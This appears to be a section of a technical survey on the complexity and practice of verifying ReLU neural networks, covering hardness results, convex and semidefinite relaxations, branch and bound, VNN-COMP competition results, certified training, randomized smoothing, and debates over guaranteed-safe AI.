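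The result settles a question left open by *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024). It also applies to deciding whether one zonotope contains another, a geometric problem from control and robotics. A zonotope is the set of all sums t₁w₁ + … + tₙwₙ, where the vectors wᵢ are fixed and each tᵢ lies between 0 and 1. In a network with one hidden layer and no bias terms, the ReLUs with positive output weights define one zonotope, and those with negative output weights define a second. The output is positive for some input exactly when the second zonotope does not contain the first.

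If the number of layers is unlimited, a single input is enough to make the problem hard. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer. Depth can make even such a narrow network complicated. For example, the function

t(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it twice gives two such peaks, and applying it 20 times gives 524,288. A network with 40 ReLUs can therefore have about a million linear pieces on a single interval.

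### Hardness of approximation

A certified radius that was always at least half of r₀ would be useful even if r₀ were too hard to compute. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) show in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee this unless P = NP, at least when perturbations are measured by the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs. For this measure, if P ≠ NP, the worst-case ratio of r₀ to the radius certified by any polynomial-time algorithm is at least about ln n for large n, where n is the number of neurons. They prove this by reduction from set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the given sets as possible.

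No ratio can be guaranteed if some networks have no adversarial example in the allowed range. An example is the three-colour network of Froese and colleagues, with 5.5 subtracted from its output and positive outputs forbidden. At x₀ = 0 there are no spikes, so the output is −5.5. If three suitable points exist, some input gives an output of 0.5 and r₀ is finite. If not, the output never exceeds −0.5 and r₀ is infinite. With k colours, deciding whether suitable points exist is NP-hard, and any algorithm with a guaranteed ratio would decide it by distinguishing finite r₀ from infinite r₀. Fu used the same idea to show that it is NP-hard to decide whether real μ is zero.

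Unlike Fu's hard cases, these do not lie on a jump. The output is always at least 0.5 away from the threshold in the case that matters, so small enough changes to the weights do not alter the answer on a bounded set of inputs. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about random changes to a network's parameters.

Another way to certify a network is to bound its Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. If the output is a distance m from the forbidden range, no perturbation smaller than m/L can cause a failure. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) proved that L is NP-hard to compute for networks with a single hidden layer.

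The local Lipschitz constant covers only a chosen set of inputs. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) showed in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* that, if the exponential time hypothesis holds, the error factor of any polynomial-time method for computing it must grow almost in proportion to the size of the network's description. Toker's result for real μ has the same form.

For networks with two hidden layers, the Lipschitz constant L over all inputs is hard to approximate within any constant factor. Froese and colleagues show this by passing the output of a network like the one above through one more ReLU. If no suitable points exist, the new network outputs 0 everywhere and L = 0. Otherwise L is positive, so any approximation with a guaranteed ratio would distinguish the two cases.

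*Iterated Narrow Networks* proves that approximating the worst-case output to within any fixed absolute error below 1/4 is also NP-hard, even with four neurons per layer.

### Four bounds for two neurons

Because of these results, most fast verifiers replace the exact problem with a relaxation. A small network shows how much different relaxations lose:

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Suppose that x₀ = 0, that each input can change by up to r, and that an output of 1 or more is forbidden. If both sums are positive, f = 2x₁. If only one is positive, f = x₁ + |x₂|. The largest possible output is therefore 2r. It reaches 1 when r = 1/2, for example at x = (1/2, 1/2), so r₀ = 1/2.

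The relaxation that takes the least computation uses interval bounds. Each of the two sums lies between −2r and 2r, so each ReLU outputs at most 2r and f is at most 4r. This bound is twice the true value because it bounds the two sums separately, although they share x₁ and x₂.

The triangle relaxation keeps track of how each ReLU's output y depends on its sum z. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, it replaces y = max(0, z) with three inequalities:

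y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These describe the triangle between the two straight pieces of the ReLU and the line that joins their ends. If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is linear and needs no relaxation. A linear program then finds the largest output that the inequalities allow. In the example l = −2r and u = 2r, so

y₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2r)/2 and y₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2r)/2.

Adding them cancels x₂ and gives f ≤ x₁ + 2r ≤ 3r. Weng and colleagues avoid solving a linear program by replacing the two lower inequalities with a single line parallel to the upper one, then computing each layer's bounds from matrix products. Their method also gives 3r here.

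Semidefinite relaxations use quadratic equations instead. Every ReLU satisfies y(y − z) = 0, because either y = 0 or y = z. Adding this equation for the two neurons and rearranging gives

(y₁ + y₂ − x₁)² + (y₁ − y₂ − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂².

The right-hand side is at most 2r², so y₁ + y₂ is at most x₁ + √2·r, and f is at most (1 + √2)r, or about 2.41r.

| Method | Largest output it allows | Certified radius |
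|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 4r | 0.25 |
| Triangle relaxation | 3r | 0.33 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 2.41r | 0.41 |
| Exact answer | 2r | 0.50 |

In a larger network, one multiplies each ReLU's equation by its own weight, adds the results, and uses a solver to search for the weights that give the best bound. These weights, or multipliers, correspond to D in D-scaling, where the entries of P = DᴴD weight the energy limits of the uncertain blocks. In both methods the search is convex, and any valid choice of weights gives a correct certificate.

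More multipliers can tighten the bound. For each ReLU, y and y − z are both nonnegative, so the product of any two such quantities from different neurons is also nonnegative. In the example, the relaxed solution that attains 2.41r violates (y₁ − z₁)(y₂ − z₂) ≥ 0, and adding this inequality lowers the bound. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) bound the local Lipschitz constant with "copositive" multipliers, which are based on these signs. They also solve the dual problem to test whether a bound is exact, much as Meinsma and colleagues used a dual description for mixed μ. Ebihara and colleagues call these programs intractable for practical networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the chosen input.

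### The convex relaxation barrier

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of a ReLU between l and u, so no convex relaxation that handles each ReLU separately, using only its own y and z, can do better than 3r in the example. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) unified the existing verifiers based on linear programming in one framework and computed the best bound it allows. This bound was not much closer to the results of attacks than the bounds of faster methods, so they concluded that the whole class has an inherent limit.

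*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gives one of several ways around this limit. It still relaxes one neuron at a time, but it uses the neuron's separate inputs as well as their weighted sum. In the example, x₁ is at most r, so y₁ ≤ r + x₂ and y₂ ≤ r − x₂. Adding these gives f ≤ 2r, which is exact. The triangle relaxation gives a looser bound because it uses only the range of x₁ + x₂.

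Another way is to relax several neurons jointly, using a convex set that contains every combination of outputs they can produce. For a single hidden layer, the smallest such set gives exact bounds, because a linear function has the same maximum on a set as on its convex hull. But describing that set takes much more computation than describing a triangle for each neuron.

With more layers, even the best joint relaxation of each layer can fail. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes

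u₁ = max(0, −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) give u = (2, 0) and u = (0, 2). Their midpoint (1, 1) would make the output 0, but no allowed input produces it, and the true minimum is 1. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time has to pass a convex set to the next layer. This set includes the midpoint, so the relaxation cannot prove that the output stays above 0.

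The gap between μ and D-scaling in Morton and Doyle's example arises in the same way.

Mao and colleagues prove that for every number T, there is a network for which the best layer-by-layer relaxation is off by at least T. Relaxing any fixed number of consecutive layers together does not bound the error, and neither does replacing ReLUs with other common activation functions.

They also give two remedies. One is to split the input set into convex pieces, as branch and bound does. The other is to rewrite the network with a polynomial number of extra ReLUs, so that it computes the same function but a joint relaxation of each layer becomes exact. Rewriting the network cannot do the same for relaxations that treat ReLUs one at a time. Neither remedy makes verification easy in general, since a polynomial-time method that was always exact would prove that P = NP.

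### Functions that a relaxation can bound exactly

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) studies whether any of the many networks that compute the same piecewise linear function has exact bounds. With the right network, the triangle relaxation can be exact for every convex piecewise linear function of one input, but interval bounds cannot. Joint relaxations can be exact for all piecewise linear functions of one input, including nonconvex ones, with a single layer.

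According to Mao and colleagues, even with two inputs, the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂). A joint relaxation can give exact bounds, and for the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1, the number of neurons it must treat together does not grow with d. The output of the two-neuron network above also contains a maximum, since it equals x₁ + max(|x₁|, |x₂|).

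These theorems matter for training as well as verification. They imply that a network that will be certified with a particular relaxation cannot learn certain functions and still have exact bounds.

### Comparison with μ

A ReLU is similar to an uncertain real gain. Its output is y = δz, where δ is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so one can collect the δ's of all the ReLUs in a diagonal matrix Δ and the weights in a matrix M, as for a feedback loop with uncertain gains. Both problems are hard because of the number of combinations. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns of active neurons, and the box of possible values for n independent real gains has 2ⁿ corners.

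ReLU verification is simpler than the μ problem in that every failure of a ReLU network has a short proof. For μ, a bad corner of the box provides such a proof only in the simplest real problems. With repeated real unknowns, the smallest failure may lie inside the box and be a solution of a high-degree polynomial equation. Fu's construction can turn any polynomial that equals 1 at zero into such a μ problem, and nobody knows whether the problem of deciding if a general polynomial has a root in a box is in NP.

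Having few unknowns simplifies computing μ more than it simplifies verifying a network. With one real parameter, the determinant is a polynomial in that parameter whose degree is at most the size of M, so it has few roots, however often the parameter appears. A deep network with one input can have exponentially many linear pieces, which is why verification is NP-complete even then. The number of uncertain parameters in a μ problem is therefore more like the number of ReLUs in a network than the number of inputs.

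Approximation guarantees also differ between μ and ReLU network verification. Some fast bounds on μ are guaranteed to be within a certain ratio of its true value, and Fu's proof that no ratio can be guaranteed relies on repeated real unknowns. For ReLU networks, a guaranteed ratio is impossible even with one hidden layer, if the network might have no adversarial example. Network verification therefore resembles the worst case of μ, even though no ReLU is repeated.

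D-scaling is exact for every matrix M with up to three full complex blocks, but the triangle relaxation can be inexact with a single ReLU. For max(0, x₁ + x₂) + x₁ − x₂ with inputs between −r and r, the true maximum is 2r, while the relaxation gives an upper bound of 3r. The relaxation is exact when each ReLU is either always active or always inactive on the allowed inputs.

Both problems also become easy under certain sign conditions. If no weight after the first layer is negative, the output is a convex function of the input, and a linear program can find its exact minimum using only the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. Froese and colleagues show that computing one version of the Lipschitz constant takes polynomial time for such networks. If no entry of M is negative and the unknowns are separate, μ equals the spectral radius ρ(M).

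The two problems differ in what the δ's represent. In a feedback loop, δ is unknown and can take any value in its range, whatever the signal, whereas in a network the input determines every δ, so there may be no input that activates two given ReLUs together. A relaxation that ignores this allows behaviour that the network cannot produce. The extra perturbations that D-scaling covers can occur in components that vary with time, but the extra points in a ReLU's triangle don't correspond to anything the network computes, because the computer always evaluates max(0, z), apart from rounding.

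Because the loop is linear, a bound on μ guarantees stability for every input signal, whereas a certified radius for a classifier covers only the neighbourhood of one input, so each image needs its own certificate. However, the verifier uses the weights of the actual network rather than an approximate model, and its main modelling assumption is the set of allowed inputs. A certificate for changes of up to r in each pixel does not cover a rotation that changes some pixels by more than r.

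## Measured gaps in neural network verification

Because a certificate covers the neighbourhood of only one image, researchers measure the gap over a set of test images. A network's robust accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every change of size up to r. Since even one image can be too hard to decide exactly, they bound this share from both sides. Certified accuracy, the lower bound, is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no such change alters the answer. Attacked accuracy, the upper bound, is the share that the network still classifies correctly after the strongest known attacks. For each image in the difference, either the image is safe and the verifier failed to prove it, or the attacks missed a counterexample.

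### Certified and attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10

The usual test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 test images. An attacker may change each colour value by up to a fixed radius, typically 2/255 or 8/255 of its full range. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer network for certification at each radius. They also give results for its "teacher", a network with the same architecture trained only to resist attacks.

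| Radius | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | For certification | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 2/255 | Against attacks only | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| 8/255 | For certification | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| 8/255 | Against attacks only | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |

At a radius of 2/255, the robust accuracy of the network trained for certification lies between 65.08% and 68.39%, a gap of 3.3 percentage points, or about 330 images in 10,000. At 8/255 the gap is under one point, so the attack missed very few failures, but the network still fails on at least 63% of the images.

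For the teacher at 2/255, the gap appears to be about 72 points, but the "about 0" comes from ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. If those ten were a random sample, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the verifier would certify fewer than 26% of all images in that time. The gap would then still be more than 46 points, but we don't know how many of the undecided images are safe.

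In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 is 40.39%, achieved by SortNet, whose architecture cannot magnify a change in its input. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods of this kind the unquestioned state of the art at that radius. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reported an attacked accuracy of about 74% with a much larger network. The difference of about 34 points measures how much apparent robustness a user gives up by insisting on a certificate. It is not the gap for a single network, and it does not measure the error of any verifier, because the two networks differ in size, architecture and training data.

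Comparing networks with the same architecture removes part of this problem. Melis and colleagues report attacked accuracy as high as 73.62% at 2/255 for their seven-layer network, which is 8.5 points above their best certified accuracy. They trained the version that reached 73.62% without regard to certification.

### Combining a relaxation with branch and bound

Melis and colleagues computed their certified accuracies with α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier that combines a fast relaxation with branch and bound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes its developers' description of the method. The verifier encloses each ReLU between straight lines and uses these lines to bound the network's output. For a ReLU whose input z can change sign, the lower line is y = αz. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a correct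 bound, and the verifier adjusts the α's to tighten it.

If the bound does not settle the question, the verifier picks a ReLU and considers z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately. The ReLU is linear in each case and needs no relaxation. We can follow this in the two-neuron network of the previous section,

f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Suppose that each input can change by up to r = 0.4 and that outputs of 1 or more are forbidden. The true maximum is 2r = 0.8, so the network is safe, but the triangle relaxation allows 3r = 1.2. Splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂ gives two cases:

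- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second at most 0.8, so this piece is safe.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the relaxation still allows 1.2, at x₁ = x₂ = 0.4. The verifier therefore splits again on the sign of x₁ − x₂. The output is then 2x₁ in one piece and x₁ + x₂ in the other, and neither exceeds 0.8.

Three pieces are enough for a proof, although two ReLUs have four patterns of signs.

The verifier also needs to use the condition that defines each piece. In a piece where z ≤ 0, it can subtract βz from the output for any β ≥ 0. This never lowers the output within the piece, so an upper bound on the result over the whole box is also an upper bound on the output in the piece. For example, the largest value of 2x₁ + x₂ over the box is 3r. In the piece where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, choosing β = 1 reduces the expression to x₁ and lowers the bound to r, the exact maximum in that piece.

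Splitting real parameters in a μ problem can continue indefinitely, whereas splitting ReLUs ends once each piece fixes the sign of every ReLU's input. In practice, the verifier must stop long before it has tried every combination of signs. It uses graphics processors to calculate bounds quickly, adds inequalities to tighten them, and can split input ranges instead of ReLUs. For smaller networks, it can also pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver, which handles the choice of signs directly. In 2025, the developers added a technique that reduces the number of pieces. It more than halved the running time of some proofs that a neural network controller is stable.

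Complete verification still takes a lot of computing power. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used a cluster with four Nvidia H100 processors in each machine to obtain certified accuracies this way. Smaller networks need much less, and engineers can now run the method from MATLAB, which has included an interface to the α,β-CROWN verifier since its first release of 2026. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates the interface on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017.

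### What the verifiers decide in competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organizers run the tools on cloud machines of equal cost, award 10 points for a correct answer and subtract 150 for a wrong one. In the main track in 2025, α,β-CROWN verified the property in 55% of the 2,699 cases, refuted it with a counterexample in 40% and left the other 124 cases, just under 5%, undecided.

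These averages hide large differences between groups of cases, as α,β-CROWN's results on six of the groups show. The transformers and VGG-16 were in a separate track.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per case | Verified | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 125 | 0 | 75 |
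| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | at most 20 minutes on average | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The sentence classifiers account for 40% of the cases in the main track. All 124 undecided cases come from image classifiers, including 71 from CIFAR-100. The number of parameters predicts difficulty poorly, since the verifier decided every case for the largest network. Some of those cases allow changes to only a few pixels, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed.

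These shares also differ from certified accuracies because some benchmarks leave out certain images. The α,β-CROWN team proposed several of the benchmarks, including the CIFAR-100 and transformer cases. To make the CIFAR-100 cases harder, it removed images that a simple relaxation could certify. For the transformers it also removed images on which an attack succeeded, which explains why the verifier refuted none.

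In 2026 the main track grew to 3,373 cases, with time limits totaling 132 hours. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN again came first among 13 tools. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was a new tool that its developers at Stony Brook University had built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A deliberately simple program that runs an attack and then a relaxation, without branch and bound, finished ninth.

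### Wrong answers

In 2025 the organizers found no wrong answers from α,β-CROWN, but the counts for other tools depended on how the organizers treated rounding. When they required a counterexample to violate the property exactly on their machines, they counted 62 wrong answers or missing counterexamples, 55 of them from SobolBox. When they allowed an error of one part in a million, the count rose to 495, with 437 from SobolBox and the other 58 from CORA, NNV, NeuralSAT and PyRAT. SobolBox looks for failures by sampling and optimization, and its developer acknowledges that its "safe" answers are not proofs.

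NNV's score on the CIFAR-100 benchmark depended on which rule the organizers used. NNV reported 190 of the 200 cases as safe, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 29, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 cases. Under the exact rule, the organizers still credited both tools for all these answers and ranked NNV first on the benchmark. When they allowed for rounding, they counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong, and its score fell to zero. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, so a "safe" answer from NNV is not always a proof.

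Another 50 cases contained planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN, whose developers had built this test, found a counterexample in every case. NeuralSAT reported 12 of the cases as safe, and CORA reported 18 as safe. The exact rule gave the two tools points for these false certificates, but the tolerant rule penalized all 30.

Under the 2026 compromise that Ladner and colleagues report, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the specification exactly, but its output may miss the forbidden range by up to 10⁻⁴. A counterexample that needs this allowance earns full points, but the organizers do not use that counterexample to penalize a tool that called the case safe. Two contradictory answers can therefore both earn points.

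A (D,G) certificate for μ is easier to check than a branch-and-bound proof, which may depend on bounds for a huge number of pieces. Kaulen and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to supply proofs of their "safe" answers.

The verifier itself can also be proved correct, at least if it is simple. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) gives such a proof for a program that uses bounds on how much a network can magnify a change to its input. On handwritten digits, the program's certified accuracy is 0.3 points below the best result from a program without such a proof. On CIFAR-10, however, its network has an ordinary accuracy of 57.7%, about 30 points below the most advanced networks of its kind.

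### Training the network to suit the bound

Certified training changes the network so that a bound on it becomes tight. The two-neuron network shows how this can work. Its interval bound is 4r, twice the true maximum. The simpler network

g(x) = max(0, 2x₁)

has an interval bound of 2r, which is exact. It gives the same output as f whenever |x₂| ≤ |x₁|, but not elsewhere. At x = (0, r), for instance, f = r and g = 0. If the correct answer depends on x₂ at such points, replacing f with g makes the bound exact at the cost of accuracy.

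In certified training, an optimizer makes such changes gradually, by adjusting the weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Current methods combine two losses:

(1 − w) · (loss on attacked images) + w · (loss according to interval bounds).

Attacked images alone underestimate the worst-case loss, and interval bounds overestimate it. Melis and colleagues replace the usual attack loss with one that rewards the network for matching its teacher's answers. On TinyImageNet, they tried values of w from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Ordinary and attacked accuracy rose as w fell. Certified accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply because the loss no longer strongly penalized loose bounds.

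Training with a tighter relaxation than intervals consistently gives worse results, so the best bound for evaluating a trained network is not necessarily the best one for training it. Melis and colleagues cite an explanation by Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the loss less continuous and harder to optimize.

How much ordinary accuracy the certified network loses depends on the task and the radius. On handwritten digits, where each pixel can change by up to 0.1, it scores 0.2 points below its teacher. On CIFAR-10, it scores 9.5 points below at a radius of 2/255 and 19.9 points below at 8/255, while its accuracy under attack is only 4.0 and 5.3 points lower at those radii.

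Part of this loss in accuracy comes from the training method. At a radius of 2/255, a network trained with interval bounds alone has 67.5% ordinary accuracy and 56.0% certified accuracy, and newer methods have raised both by roughly 10 points. At 8/255, they have raised ordinary accuracy by about 5 points but certified accuracy by less than one. Better training has therefore barely raised the certified accuracy of ReLU networks at the larger radius, although SortNet's result shows that another architecture can do better.

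Certified training resembles controller design by D–K iteration. Both favour systems that are easy to certify and may reject a better system because its bound is loose. But D–K iteration uses a valid upper bound on μ throughout, whereas the combined loss in certified training is not a bound, so only a separate verification after training produces a certificate.

### Certificates from random noise

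Randomized smoothing replaces the relaxation with random sampling. In the standard version, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, the certificate applies to a smoothed network and not to the original. The smoothed network adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image and returns the class that the original network chooses most often. Suppose that the original network chooses this class with probability p, which is above 1/2. Then no change of Euclidean length below

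R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

alters the smoothed network's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a normal variable falls with probability p.

The noisy versions of an image form a cloud around it, and changing the image shifts the whole cloud. Among all networks that choose the class with probability p, the most vulnerable has a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, at distance R from the image. When the shift reaches R, half of the cloud lies beyond the boundary and the probability falls to 1/2. For any other network, the probability after the same shift is at least as high. Because the formula uses only p, it is exact for a flat boundary and usually conservative for others.

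The certificate is statistical because p must be estimated from samples. If all N noisy images receive the same class, then p is at least δ^(1/N) with confidence 1 − δ. Control engineers use the same calculation to choose a number of random tests. The conclusion here is stronger, because if the bound on p is correct, there are no failures within R.

With N = 100,000 and δ = 0.001, the highest lower bound the samples can give for p is about 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. A larger radius requires more samples or stronger noise, and stronger noise makes the images harder to classify.

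These radii are not directly comparable with the CIFAR-10 figures above. An image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by 2/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.43. With σ = 0.25, a p of about 0.96 is enough to certify that distance. Changing each value by 8/255 moves the image 1.74, or about 7σ, which is far more than 100,000 samples can certify.

The method only needs to run the original network, so it can handle networks too large for a complete verifier. But the user has to accept the smoothed network's accuracy, and each answer takes many runs.

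### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks because they contain more kinds of nonlinear operations. To make verification easier, the two vision transformers in VNN-COMP have only two or three layers and use a substitute for the usual normalization. They classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Even with these simplifications, and with changes of at most 1/255 to each pixel value, α,β-CROWN left 75 of 200 cases undecided. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 90,000 times as large as the larger of these networks.

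In the competition's sentence classifiers, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network then assigns the sentence to one of two classes depending, for example, on whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers defined the allowed inputs by rewriting each sentence in several ways and drawing the smallest box around the resulting lists. The certificate covers the small network on this box, but not the language model that produced the numbers.

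This box can contain points that no sentence produces, so some of the 647 counterexamples may not correspond to anything a user could write. A new rewording can also fall outside the box, where the certificate does not apply.

One could instead check actual wording changes, but their number grows quickly as more tokens (words or parts of words) are replaced. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 5 million ways to replace one token and more than 10¹³ ways to replace two.

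### Shorter proofs about a small transformer

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of complete but very small transformers. Each had one attention layer and had learned to output the largest of K numbers. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input and counts the correct answers. With K = 4 and 64 possible values for each number, this takes about 17 million runs. With K = 20, it would take more than 10³⁶.

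A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the model works. For example, if the model attends most to the largest number and then copies whichever number it attends to, the proof can bound these two steps separately instead of testing every combination of inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a researcher turns the explanation into a program that calculates a worst-case bound on accuracy from the model's weights. If the explanation is false, the bound is still valid but weak.

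The shorter proofs gave looser bounds. An explanation does not account for every detail of the weights, and the proof has to use the worst case for whatever is left out. Suppose the correct answer leads the next best by 10 points and each of four unexplained parts could reduce this lead by up to 3. The proof has to allow for a total reduction of 12, so it cannot guarantee the answer. The four parts may never all act in the same direction, and the true reduction may never exceed 5, but showing this would require a longer proof.

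Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of such errors as a key obstacle. They find that more faithful explanations lead to tighter bounds, so understanding a model can partly make up for the looseness of a short proof's bound. They suggest future work might replace worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behaviour. This could make the results more accurate for larger models, but the results would no longer be guarantees.

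### Should AI safety rest on such guarantees?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) argues for basing AI safety on quantitative guarantees. Its framework has three parts: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the AI system meets the specification in that model. The strongest guarantee is a formal proof, but the framework also allows weaker ones, such as a proven limit on the probability of failure, or a proof that the system approaches safe behaviour as it receives more data or computing power.

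Critics object that verification cannot scale to the systems that matter most. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports research on quantitative guarantees, but finds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems. The competition results support this assessment, since verifiers left many cases undecided even for tiny transformers. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves acknowledge that formal verification is often hard even for relatively simple programs.

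They propose to deal with the problem of scale by having the verifier check the AI system's output instead of analysing the system itself. If an AI designs a flight controller and supplies the matrices P and G with it, an eigenvalue calculation can confirm the robustness certificate, however large the AI is. The verifier would have to reject safe designs for which the AI finds no certificate, just as an engineer rejects a safe controller whose upper bound is too high. This is acceptable if the AI can usually find another design with a valid certificate. Checking the output is less useful for a conversation or a business decision, because nobody has an equivalent of the matrix inequality for those.

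An upper bound on the probability of failure is easier to obtain but may not be enough. Showing with 99.9% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses takes about 6.9 million random tests without a failure. The result covers only the kinds of use that the tests represent, and an attacker can choose others.

Even perfect verifiers would not resolve the objection about specification. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbolic models and not to the physical world, and that the most serious dangers are too complex to model well. Dalrymple and colleagues define their guarantees as holding only relative to the world model. Stating the assumptions allows others to test them, but does not make them true. Control engineers face the same problem when a certificate for gain errors leaves out a delay, even though their physical models are far better than any existing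 model of how an AI system affects society.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues for a more fundamental limit. Individual cases, it argues, can contain more information than a fixed set of axioms can describe, so a sound verification system must leave some cases unverified however much computing power it has. This limit cannot apply to the ReLU problems in this section, because a complete verifier decides each of them in finite time. Their practical obstacles are computing time and the choice of specification.

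More recently, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposed the narrower goal of using formal verification to secure AI systems and the infrastructure that trains and runs them. It acknowledges that proofs cannot remove every risk, but predicts that AI programming tools will make verified software much cheaper. Vibecheck's second place suggests that such tools can already help to build a competitive verifier, although a competition result does not prove that the program is free of errors. Conventional software also has an advantage over neural networks, because engineers can often restructure a program to make its proof easier without changing what it does, whereas certified training changes the network's answers.
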